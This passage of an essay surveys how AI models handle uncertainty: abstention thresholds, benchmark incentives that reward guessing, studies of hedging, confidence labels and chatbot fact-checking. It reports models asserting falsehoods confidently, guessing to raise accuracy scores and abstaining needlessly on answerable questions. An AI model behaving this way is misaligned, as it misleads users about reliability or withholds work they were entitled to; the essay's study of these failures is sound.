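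The formula assumes no penalty for abstaining. If the model loses A points for leaving the patient without a diagnosis, the threshold falls to (L − A)/(1 + L), or 0.5 when L is 3 and A is 1. The penalty can also depend on the mistake. Suppose the model loses 1 point for telling a healthy patient that she is ill and 9 points for telling an ill patient that she is healthy. If its credence that the patient is ill is 0.63, it may then say that she is ill, but that credence would have to be below 0.10 for it to say that she is healthy.

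### Inductive risk

Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to make value judgments because of this risk. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and that decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient requires much stronger evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

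Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists do not have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. The same hypothesis may matter to many decisions, and a mistake may be more serious in some than in others, so no single threshold would suit them all. If the hospital's model gives a probability of 0.63, that can be enough for one doctor to prescribe a harmless pill but not enough for another to operate.

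Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports that the probability is 0.63 accepts a claim about the evidence, and that claim could also be wrong. In 2000 Heather Douglas argued that value judgments enter even earlier. In one of her examples, pathologists studying dioxin looked for tumours on slides of rat livers and disagreed about some of them. Counting the borderline slides as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous than leaving them out does, and any probability later calculated from the counts depends on that choice. Developers make similar choices when they label ambiguous medical records.

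Even so, Jeffrey's division of labour seems better when the user sees a reliable number, because the user usually knows more about the consequences of a mistake. But a chatbot that answers in prose either says that a drug is safe or doesn't, and an agent that places orders acts before anyone sees a probability. Such systems use some value of L even if nobody chose it.

### Who should set the cost of error

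A developer can't choose one value of L for every question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of an elevator. They also note that OpenAI's published specification for its models only ranks the outcomes, with a right answer best, no answer second and a wrong answer last. Every positive L fits that ranking, so the ranking allows any threshold between 0 and 1. A developer has a commercial reason to choose a low L if users prefer confident answers, as DeVilling says human raters do.

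Users know more about the stakes, but they rarely state them, and a mistake may harm someone else. A doctor in a hurry may want an answer at 60% confidence when the patient would suffer from a mistake. The hospital is better placed to set a default value for each task, perhaps 9 for drug interactions and 1 for drafting letters. It could let doctors raise the value freely but lower it only when a mistake would not harm the patient. The developer would then have to supply a model that works at whatever threshold the hospital chooses.

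### Why error-free training text still produces errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues try to explain why models so often answer when they should abstain. Their argument has two parts, and the first concerns pre-training.

They show that generating true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Take a set of plausible statements, some valid (V) and the rest errors (E), and a test in which half the items are valid statements drawn as in the training text and half are errors drawn at random. A language model can take this test if it counts a statement as valid whenever it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|. If err is the probability that the model generates an error and err_test is its error rate on the test, then

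err ≥ 2 × err_test − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, is the difference between the training text and the model's own output in the share of statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. Pre-training tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, the model could fit its training text better by scaling the probabilities of those statements up or down.

The proof covers each kind of mistake on the test. If the model mistakes an error for a valid statement, it generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|, while the error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so these mistakes count at least twice as much in generation as on the test. If the model mistakes valid statements for errors, their probabilities lie below the 1/|E| cutoff. When δ is small, the model puts about as much of its total probability below the cutoff as the training text does. Valid statements can hold at most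 |V|/|E| of that probability, so the rest goes to errors.

A second theorem applies this to arbitrary facts such as birthdays. It assumes that each question has one right answer, which chance picked from a list of equally likely options, independently of all the other answers. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples N. With a probability of at least 99%,

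err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays.

The singleton rate is the share of examples that occur exactly once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, it is close to the probability that the next example will be new. For a new question, the data contain no information about the answer. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* treats unseen answers as if they were chosen at random after training, so no algorithm can do better than guess. The no-free-lunch theorem relies on a similar independence between cases. Such independence is reasonable to assume for birthdays, although it is a strange assumption about the whole world.

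Kalai and colleagues illustrate the theorem by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the data, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This is a simplification, because with δ = 0 the formula guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% for a million examples and 19% for a billion. The singleton rate is also a share of examples, not of distinct facts. If the data mention one person's birthday 91 times and nine other people's once each, nine of the ten facts are singletons but the singleton rate is 9%. The bound is close to the best possible, because Kalai and colleagues describe an algorithm whose error rate is about equal to the singleton rate.

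The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods, that users ask the same sorts of questions as the training data contain, and that each answer can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors when these assumptions fail. But the result no longer holds without the condition on δ. A model that says "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but its δ is large because the training text is full of answers. So the theorem explains why a model makes things up after pre-training, but does not show that every language model must. Vempala (2025), a coauthor, said in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that later training could in principle reduce the hallucination rate to zero.

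A small δ is also a much weaker condition than calibrated confidence in a model's answers. A fine-tuned model can have a large δ because it abstains often and still be right 90% of the time when it claims 90% confidence.

Some invented facts need another explanation. Books and articles tend to appear in many reference lists, so few should appear only once in the training data, yet models have often made up references. Kalai and colleagues suggest this may happen because the models are poorly suited to storing such facts, just as models that read text as tokens are poorly suited to counting letters.

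### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

After pre-training, developers could teach a model to abstain, but most benchmarks give an abstention the same score as a wrong answer. This makes L zero, so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that only WildBench gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even its instructions may lead graders to score "I don't know" below a helpful answer with factual errors.

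On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the other 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but GPT-5-mini scores higher for any wrong-answer penalty L above about 0.08. When the prompt told both models always to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so o4-mini had been ahead only because it guessed more.

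Such scores plausibly influence how developers train and select models, but Kalai and colleagues did not test this. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its abstentions lowered its accuracy, so a developer will sometimes accept that loss. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) also warns that not every wrong answer is a guess, citing models' repetition of common human misconceptions. A model that is 95% sure of a falsehood will still assert it when L is 9.

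### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how the test scores its answers, which they call an open rubric. The prompt can state the penalty for a wrong answer or an equivalent reward for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t, the model should answer when p, its probability of being right, is above t. A reward of 0.75 for abstaining therefore sets the same threshold as a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer.

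A February 2026 test put the SimpleQA questions to four frontier models, with and without a stated rubric. It also included a simple check against errors, in which the model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Each cell in the table gives the average score without the check, then with it.

| Model | Penalty 0, not stated | Penalty 1, not stated | Penalty 0, stated | Penalty 1, stated |
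|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The check lowered ordinary accuracy (the first column) for every model, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject a method that reduces errors. With the rubric stated, the check improved every score, including those at penalty 0. But the check worked differently at penalty 0, where the prompt told the model never to abstain, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead. The gain in that column shows that a second attempt helps a little, not that abstaining no longer lowers accuracy.

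Stating a penalty of 1 also raised the scores without the check, from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5 and from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4. The models abstained more as the stated penalty increased, but at penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by saying "I don't know" to every question. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9.

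Kalai and colleagues used default settings and say they did not run a controlled comparison between models. They acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, so an open rubric doesn't test whether a model can judge the stakes for itself. Sorting every reply into right, wrong or abstained also leaves no category for a hedged reply such as "I would guess".

### Whether models apply a stated threshold

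A model that abstains more often when the prompt states a threshold may be reacting to the mention of abstaining rather than the number. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the rate to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher threshold made the models abstain slightly less.

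One of Moon's checks doesn't require knowing what a model believes. If a model declines a question when the threshold is 0.5, it should also decline it at 0.9. Some versions broke this rule or similar ones on many questions, up to 40% for one of them. Moon then told the models the probability that their answer was right, so they didn't have to estimate anything. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it.

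These models are small, and their near-total failure may not extend to frontier models. On a related set of questions, none of the four finished models abstained detectably more at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.75, whereas Kalai and colleagues' frontier models did respond to the threshold. The criticism of the method still applies to frontier models, because a rise in abstention doesn't by itself show that a model compares its confidence with the threshold. Prompt wording also affects abstention in larger models. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B, given a prompt written for GPT-4o, abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. Of 20 paraphrases of that prompt, 13 produced abstention rates above 80% at a threshold of 100%.

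Alternatively, the model can report its confidence and a separate program can compare it with the threshold, following Jeffrey's division of labour. Moon cites the RiskEval benchmark, on which models' abstention hardly varied with the stated penalty, but applying a threshold to their stated confidence afterwards improved their scores. In Moon's own tests, such a program guaranteed that a higher threshold never led to more answers. It also scored better than the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 0.5 when Moon had calibrated the confidence on the same kind of questions. When Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and tested it on another, the program scored worse than that line at 0.75.

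### Committing to questions nobody can answer

For some questions, no available evidence moves the probability far from one half. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 frontier models whether a share price would be higher ten trading days later, which is close to a coin toss. The models could answer with a probability, search the web for information up to the present, or decline to answer, calling the outcome unpredictable. Aggarwal counted any answer as a commitment. The table gives the commitment rate over 40 cases.

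| What the model received | Commitment rate |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| The question and two prices | 14.8% |
| A full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| A full panel for a different asset | 3.5% |
| A full panel and an instruction to be thorough and diligent | 47.6% |
| A full panel and an instruction to judge first whether the question is knowable | 10.2% |

The panels in this test contained real data, so Aggarwal ran a second test on 24 cases with invented panels to find out whether the information mattered. The invented panels used prices and indicators from other dates, adjusted to look consistent. The models committed 24.5% of the time with a shorter panel of four kinds of data, 37.6% with a real full panel, and 36.8% with a fully invented one. Adding invented indicators therefore increased commitment about as much as adding real ones. The paper sometimes describes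 the shorter panel as no panel at all, which makes the comparison look cleaner than it is.

The averages combine models that behaved very differently. The three Claude models committed 1.4% of the time with the short panel and 40.3% with the full one, real or invented. Three other models committed almost every time whatever they saw, and four never did, although one of these mostly produced output the scoring program couldn't read.

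Between the bare question and the full panel, commitment rose by 48 percentage points, but the stated probabilities' average distance from 50% rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 points. The failure is therefore milder than the commitment rates suggest. A forecast of 52% is nearly right for a coin toss, and on Jeffrey's view a model that gives one has done its job. Only 7.5% of the responses to the full panel were commitments with a probability at least 15 points from 50%. But the prompt asked for a directional call to pass on to a client, and a probability of 57.7% justifies such a call only if L is below about 1.4.

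The forecasts also did worse than always predicting 50%, with a Brier score of 0.281 compared with 0.25. They got the direction wrong more often than right. But the models' forecasts agreed 90% of the time, so a few price reversals in the period Aggarwal chose could explain this.

Asking the models to judge first whether the question was knowable reduced commitment far more than asking them to be thorough and diligent. With the full panel, they classed 90% of the cases as unknowable and committed on fewer than 1% of those. Nearly all the remaining commitments came from cases they had classed as knowable. Aggarwal concludes that the models can recognise an unknowable question but don't use this judgment unless prompted to make it. The instruction may also work partly as a hint. In pilot runs, Aggarwal found that an explicit "unknowable" option suppressed the effect by supplying the safe answer,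 and a question about knowability could do the same.

### Abstaining too often

A model can avoid answering unknowable questions by declining every question. To check for this, Aggarwal also asked questions that the panels did answer, such as whether a displayed indicator was above 42.6. The 12 models declined none of these 864 questions. The questions required only reading a number, so they don't show how models behave when they have to rely on their own knowledge.

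In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight current models 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research. One of the five options was "I abstain from answering". When the right answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained 0.2% of the time. The rates were about 6% for two Gemini models, 36% to 49% for three Claude models and 63% for ChatGPT Astra. When the researchers replaced the right answer with a wrong one, abstention rose by only five percentage points on average. The rise was statistically significant only for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, at about 11 points each.

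Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as false if the right answer was available. But a model that can't identify the right option may do well to abstain, and the prompt specified no penalty to help it decide. Astra abstained the most and also had the highest overall accuracy, 54%, on a measure that counts an abstention as correct when the right answer is missing. That is only slightly better than always abstaining, which would score 50%. Still, the published rates imply that when the right answer was available and Astra chose an answer, it was right about nine times in ten. Astra's caution might suit a user for whom L is 9, but not one who only wants a best guess.

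Researchers can test whether a model's abstentions are needless by making it answer those questions anyway. Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA figures allow a rough version of this test. When the prompt told GPT-5-mini always to guess, it answered another 5.8% of the questions correctly and another 55.9% incorrectly. If its other answers stayed the same, it was right on about 9% of the questions it had previously declined, so declining them was better on average for any L above about 0.1. The same calculation gives about 27% for Claude Opus 4.5, so its abstentions were better on average for any L above roughly 0.4. These averages could hide some questions that each model should have answered.

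An instruction that prevents unsupported answers can also make a model withhold good ones. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both older models, were given such an instruction. They never answered when they should have abstained, but they declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. The test had only 50 questions, so the 10% is imprecise.

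A hospital can run the forced-answer test on its own cases and compare the result with a threshold that accounts for A, the harm from abstaining. If a specialist can see the patient within the hour, declining to give a diagnosis does little harm. At night in a clinic with no specialist, A may be large enough that the model should give its best guess from the same evidence.

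## Putting uncertainty into words

A model with enough evidence to answer must still choose between "she has the condition", "she probably has it" and "she may have it". Most readers never see a probability, so the wording is their only guide to how far to trust the answer.

### Norms of assertion

Paul Grice proposed in 1975 that conversation depends on maxims that speakers follow and expect others to follow, including one against saying anything for which you lack adequate evidence. Timothy Williamson later defended a stricter rule, that one should assert only what one knows. One of his arguments uses a lottery in which you hold one of a million tickets and the draw has taken place. A friend who hasn't seen the result shouldn't tell you flatly that you have lost, even though the probability is 99.9999%, but could say that you have almost certainly lost. Williamson explains that the flat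 statement is wrong because your friend doesn't know that you lost.

The main rival rule requires only justified belief. Suppose a laboratory swaps two blood samples, and a doctor with every reason to trust the result tells a healthy patient that she is anaemic. Under the rival rule he did nothing wrong, while under Williamson's he broke the rule but has a good excuse. Jennifer Lackey drops the belief requirement too. In her example, a teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds still teaches it because she recognises that the evidence supports it. Lackey holds that the teacher's assertions are proper, since it would be reasonable to believe them. Her version is easier to apply to language models because it doesn't depend on whether they have beliefs.

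Suppose the hospital's model is calibrated and writes "she has the condition" whenever its credence is at least 0.95. Up to one in twenty of those statements will be false, and each false one breaks Williamson's rule. A developer could guarantee compliance only by preventing the model from making unhedged statements. The justified-belief rule permits all of these statements if a credence of 0.95 is enough justification, so a developer can comply with it and a tester can check that the model does.

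The lottery argument still matters for wording. In DeVilling's example, a chatbot with no shipping data says when a parcel will arrive. Even if 95% of such parcels arrived on the stated day, stating the day without qualification would suggest that the chatbot had information about this one. It would report the evidence it has by saying, "Parcels like this usually take three to five days."

Philosophers disagree about whether chatbots make assertions. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel argued in 2022 that an artificial speaker could perform speech acts under certain conditions. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, in *AI Assertion*, set two requirements for assertion. The speaker's outputs must have the function of describing the world, and the people it talks to must be able to sanction it for getting things wrong. They think that fine-tuning for correctness may satisfy the first requirement, but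 that current models fail the second because people can't hold a chatbot to account as they do each other. DeVilling treats the outputs as assertions because of how they function. On his view, a model that outputs "the meeting is at 3 PM" presents itself as being in a position to know, which is what matters to someone about to leave for the meeting. The sentence needs the same evidence even if Butlin and Viebahn are right and the developer, or a hospital using the model, has to answer for it.

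### Why calibration does not secure honest wording

DeVilling imagines a model that is 60% confident in its answer to "When was the steam engine invented?" and writes, "Thomas Newcomen invented the first practical steam engine in 1712." That confidence falls well short of knowledge and hardly seems enough to justify a plain statement, yet the model may be perfectly calibrated. In another of his examples, a model gives 50 answers with 70% confidence, gets exactly 35 right and words every one as "The answer is X". Its calibration error, which doesn't depend on how the answers are worded, is zero, but a reader who takes each sentence at face value will be wrong 30% of the time.

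DeVilling suggests stating answers plainly above 90% confidence, qualifying them between 60% and 80%, and opening with the uncertainty below 60%. He doesn't say what to do between 80% and 90%. This would make hedging a third option besides answering and abstaining. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue for hedging in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, using a simulation of a well-calibrated model that is wrong a quarter of the time. To bring its error rate down to 5% by abstaining, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers, because its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. If it hedged the doubtful answers instead, readers would still get the right ones and have some warning about the wrong ones.

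Yona and colleagues propose to count only confident errors as hallucinations, and to require "faithful uncertainty", meaning that the wording matches the model's internal confidence. On their definition, "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" means that it might well give a conflicting one. Meeting this standard doesn't require detecting whether an answer is right, so the standard is achievable but of limited value. A model that has wrongly learned that a treaty was signed in Lyon, and gives that answer every time, can express confidence and still be faithful. Yona and colleagues call this an honest mistake, which only better knowledge can fix. But a reader will take "I am confident" to be about the treaty, not about what the model would answer if asked again.

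### Whether models choose words that fit

To choose the right hedge, a model must know what hedges mean. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, tested whether models know this, using short stories in which the evidence was complete or incomplete. For example, a toy is hidden in a red, a green or a blue box. If the story rules out only the red box, the toy "may" be in the blue one; if it also rules out the green box, the toy "has to" be there. Four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters chose the right expression 51% to 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Four with 70 or 72 billion scored 80% to 95%.

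The smallest Qwen2 model got both versions of a story right only 2.4% of the time. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time, so the model must nearly always have given the same answer whether or not the evidence was complete. All the model families did better when "has to" was correct, so their typical mistake was to claim too much.

The second experiment used stories in which one character moves an object while another is out of the room. The models had to complete statements about the story with "I know", "I believe" or "I doubt", and were right 36% to 73% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They did much better on statements of fact than on statements about where a character would look. Some of the marking is debatable. If Ella leaves before Hunter moves the pear, "I know she will look in the old place" seems as natural as "I believe she will", and the researchers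 did not test people on the questions. All the models date from 2024, so the boxes may well be easy for newer ones.

Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, measured the match between wording and confidence in models that write out long reasoning before they answer. A separate language model rated how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1, guided by studies of how people perceive hedges. If D is this decisiveness and C is an estimate of the model's internal confidence in the step,

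faithfulness = 1 − |D − C|.

A step worded to convey 0.9 confidence when the model's confidence is 0.6 gets a faithfulness score of 0.7. The dataset scores, which average faithfulness over the range of confidence a model uses, mostly fell between about 0.65 and 0.8.

Wording that moderately matched a model's internal confidence still did not closely track its accuracy. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved 63% of olympiad mathematics problems and 6% of the very hard questions in a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam, but the average decisiveness of its wording fell only from 0.83 to 0.68. Its internal confidence, on one estimate, fell only from 0.76 to 0.71. The comparison is rough because decisiveness is averaged over all the steps, and a wrong final answer can follow many correct steps.

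Training models to reason changed how they sounded more than how confident they were. Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary models with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned on long reasoning texts. The table shows the results on graduate-level questions, including two estimates of confidence.

| Model | Decisiveness | Confidence, from activations and token probabilities | Confidence, from token probabilities alone |
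|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| The same, trained to reason | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| The same, trained to reason | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.82 |

The trained Llama sounded far less sure, although both estimates of its confidence rose slightly. It had learned phrases of hesitation and self-correction from its training texts. This matters most to users who read the reasoning, since "wait, maybe not" in the middle of a calculation isn't an assertion to anyone, and the final answer may still contain no hedging.

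These results also depend on how one estimates confidence. Across whole reasoning texts, the correlation between decisiveness and confidence was 0.63 when the estimate came from token probabilities and 0.10 when it came from resampling each step. A developer who reports that a model's wording is faithful should therefore say how they estimated confidence.

A model could also use hedges consistently but in its own way. If it always wrote "perhaps" when its confidence was 0.9, readers could learn what the word meant. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for this kind of consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by how rarely its repeated answers contradicted that sentence. They then calculated the average confidence for each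 hedge and checked how well it predicted the model's confidence in new sentences containing the same hedge.

The prediction was off by an average of 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 on other datasets. For GPT-5, the error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. The hedges were also close in value, so swapping one for another conveyed little. Most models seemed to rank their expressions in a similar order across datasets, but much of this consistency came from sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan left those out, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. For most of these models, a reader can probably learn something from whether a sentence contains a hedge, but not much from which hedge it is.

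### What readers take from the words

People disagree about what hedges mean. A 1951 American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on it, had odds of about 65 to 35 in mind. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%. In most surveys, readers take "likely" to mean about 70% on average, but individual answers vary widely. Thomas Wallsten and colleagues found in 1986 that people tend to assign the same word a higher probability when the event it describes is more common, so a "likely" snowfall suggests a higher probability in January than in October.

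When a chatbot's answers contain no hedges, readers rely on other cues to judge how reliable they are. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared models' internal confidence with people's confidence in the models' answers. People who read the default explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Rewriting the explanations so that their wording reflected the model's confidence brought people's estimates closer to the model's own and made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

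Systems can also convey confidence with a label next to the answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, began by showing such labels to eight people aged 16 to 29. Some took "85% confidence" to be the probability that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer so she didn't need to, a misreading that would lead to too little checking. Several switched between interpretations during a single interview.

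In a survey of 1,000 American adults who used chatbots at least monthly, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health or medical advice. But asking the chatbot about its confidence was one of the least common ways of verifying an answer. People mostly looked for more information online or read the sources it gave.

The experiment had 5,151 participants. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and came with one of five indicators or none. The indicators included a high- or low-confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, and source icons with wording such as "plant experts agree". Participants rated the answer and the chatbot, then learned whether the answer was correct and rated the chatbot again.

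Participants who saw a confidence indicator rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 on average, and low-confidence answers 3.62. Their average ratings for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62. The researchers had assigned the indicators regardless of whether the answers were right, so an arbitrary label affected ratings about as much as correctness did. Even low-confidence answers scored above the middle of the scale, which suggests that participants didn't read 30% as the chance of being right. The format made little difference. Plain labels produced slightly more initial trust than percentages, although most of the interviewees had said they preferred percentages.

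Once participants learned whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on their trust or overall impression, while correctness changed trust by almost two standard deviations. This suggests that a reassuring label won't protect a chatbot's reputation for long. Indicators can still be useful, because people ordinarily have to decide whether to trust an answer before they learn if it is correct.

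Trust fell by 0.57 points on average after a high-confidence indicator and by 0.41 after a low one. Warren and colleagues infer that people judge confident errors especially harshly, and suggest that developers lean towards caution. Part of the difference may simply be because high confidence had raised trust to begin with, so trust had further to fall once people judged by the outcome instead of the label. Participants also saw only one screenshot each, so they couldn't learn whether the indicator was reliable. The experiment can't show what would happen if people used a calibrated indicator for a month and learned when to rely on it.

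### The same tone on different days

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, choosing questions that people might ask about public life. Its first benchmark report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), scored the answers for factuality, transparency (including communicating uncertainty), timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods on the more sensitive topics. But some answers presented outdated information as current, or gave a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied throughout.

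TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the benchmark, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok and describes several of their errors. England last won a major football trophy in 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, but various models answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. On 15 September DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Gemini calculated small-boat arrivals for the first half of 2026 by subtracting July's arrivals from a total that ran to 1 August, so its figure of 12,210 included an extra day. If Gemini had written "about 12,200, by my own calculation", readers would have known where to look for the mistake.

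Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, sees the chatbots' tone as the main problem, because it was equally confident whether an answer was right, out of date or about something that had not happened yet. If a model answers a football question with 2022 on one day and 2025 on another, and the change came from the model and not from different search results, the model is uncertain by Yona and colleagues' definition. To be faithful, its wording should express that uncertainty, since a user who asks only once cannot notice the change. Twenty-two questions are too few to rank the chatbots, but repeating a question daily reveals unreliability that a single round of testing would miss.

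A changed answer can also be an improvement. In a separate trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about circulating claims just before publishing its fact checks, and again afterwards. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. Some models corrected themselves days later, often citing Full Fact's articles, while others kept repeating the error, which made them more consistent but less accurate. On the first day, when a picture was hours old and nobody had checked it, the models would have served readers better by saying that its origin was not yet established.

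### Fixed vocabularies

Intelligence agencies and climate scientists have tried to standardize the meaning of hedging words by defining them in official documents. The table compares the main terms in a 2015 directive for American intelligence analysts with those in the 2010 guidance of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research.

| Term | American intelligence | IPCC |
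|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (IPCC: virtually certain) | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance (IPCC: about as likely as not) | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance (IPCC: exceptionally unlikely) | 1–5% | 0–1% |

The doctor's 0.63 is "likely" in the first vocabulary and "about as likely as not" in the second, so a chatbot would have to tell its users which one it follows.

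With a fixed vocabulary, someone can test a model's wording by collecting every claim it called "likely" and checking whether 55% to 80% of them were true. The American ranges suit this test better because the IPCC's overlap. Claims that come true 97% of the time still fit the IPCC's "likely", even though the word suggests a much lower probability. A shared vocabulary would also keep a word's meaning from changing between tasks, as it did in Liu and Cohan's models.

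Getting readers to follow the official definitions is harder. In 2009 David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from IPCC reports and found that they took terms such as "likely" to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the guidance intends, even when the official table was available. Printing the range in the sentence, as in "likely (55–80%)", brought their interpretations closer to the guidance. A chatbot can do this by adding a few characters. The range alone doesn't make clear what the percentage refers to, a point on which Warren and colleagues' interviewees disagreed, so the label also has to define it as the chance that this particular claim is true.

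A probability word, like a single probability, also leaves out how much evidence supports it. A treatment that worked in 3 out of 3 patients can get the same word as one that worked in 800 out of 1,000. The IPCC has a separate confidence scale for this, based on the quality of the evidence and how consistent it is. American intelligence analysts may also state their confidence, but must not put it in the same sentence as the probability, because readers confuse the two.

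The vocabulary also works only if the probability behind it is accurate. A model that is 95% sure of a falsehood has to write "almost certain" under these rules. Because models use hedges loosely, it seems safer to have a program choose the word from a calibrated probability. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a system of this kind, which rewrites finished answers using a lexicon of hedges. It represents the meaning of each hedge as a Beta distribution over probabilities rather than a fixed range, and the distribution can be wide for a vague phrase and narrow for a precise one. The rewritten answers were better calibrated than answers from a model prompted to hedge. The most robust confidence estimates in those tests came from agreement among repeated answers, so the system has to generate several answers to choose the wording of one.

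## Sources and reasons offered in support of an answer

A model that writes "almost certain" can also give its grounds, by citing a study or writing out its reasoning. Epistemologists say that a person has propositional justification for a claim when their evidence supports it, and doxastic justification when they also believe the claim because of that evidence. Suppose a doctor has read a blood test showing that a patient is anaemic, but believes she is anaemic only because she resembles another patient who was. He has propositional justification but not doxastic justification, and he would have believed the same thing if the test had been normal.

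*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies this idea to language models. Philosophers call the link between a belief and its grounds the basing relation, and the paper argues that models' outputs systematically lack it. Models sometimes act correctly but explain the action wrongly, and sometimes diagnose a problem correctly but fail to fix it. Researchers can measure how often the link is missing by testing whether the evidence a model cites supports its claim and whether that evidence produced the answer. If the hospital model that relied on the make of scanner cited an enlarged heart, and the scan showed one, the evidence would support the diagnosis but would not have produced it.

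### Whether the source supports the claim

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a medical citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. A working link shows only that the source exists. Whether the source is adequate depends on the strength of the study.

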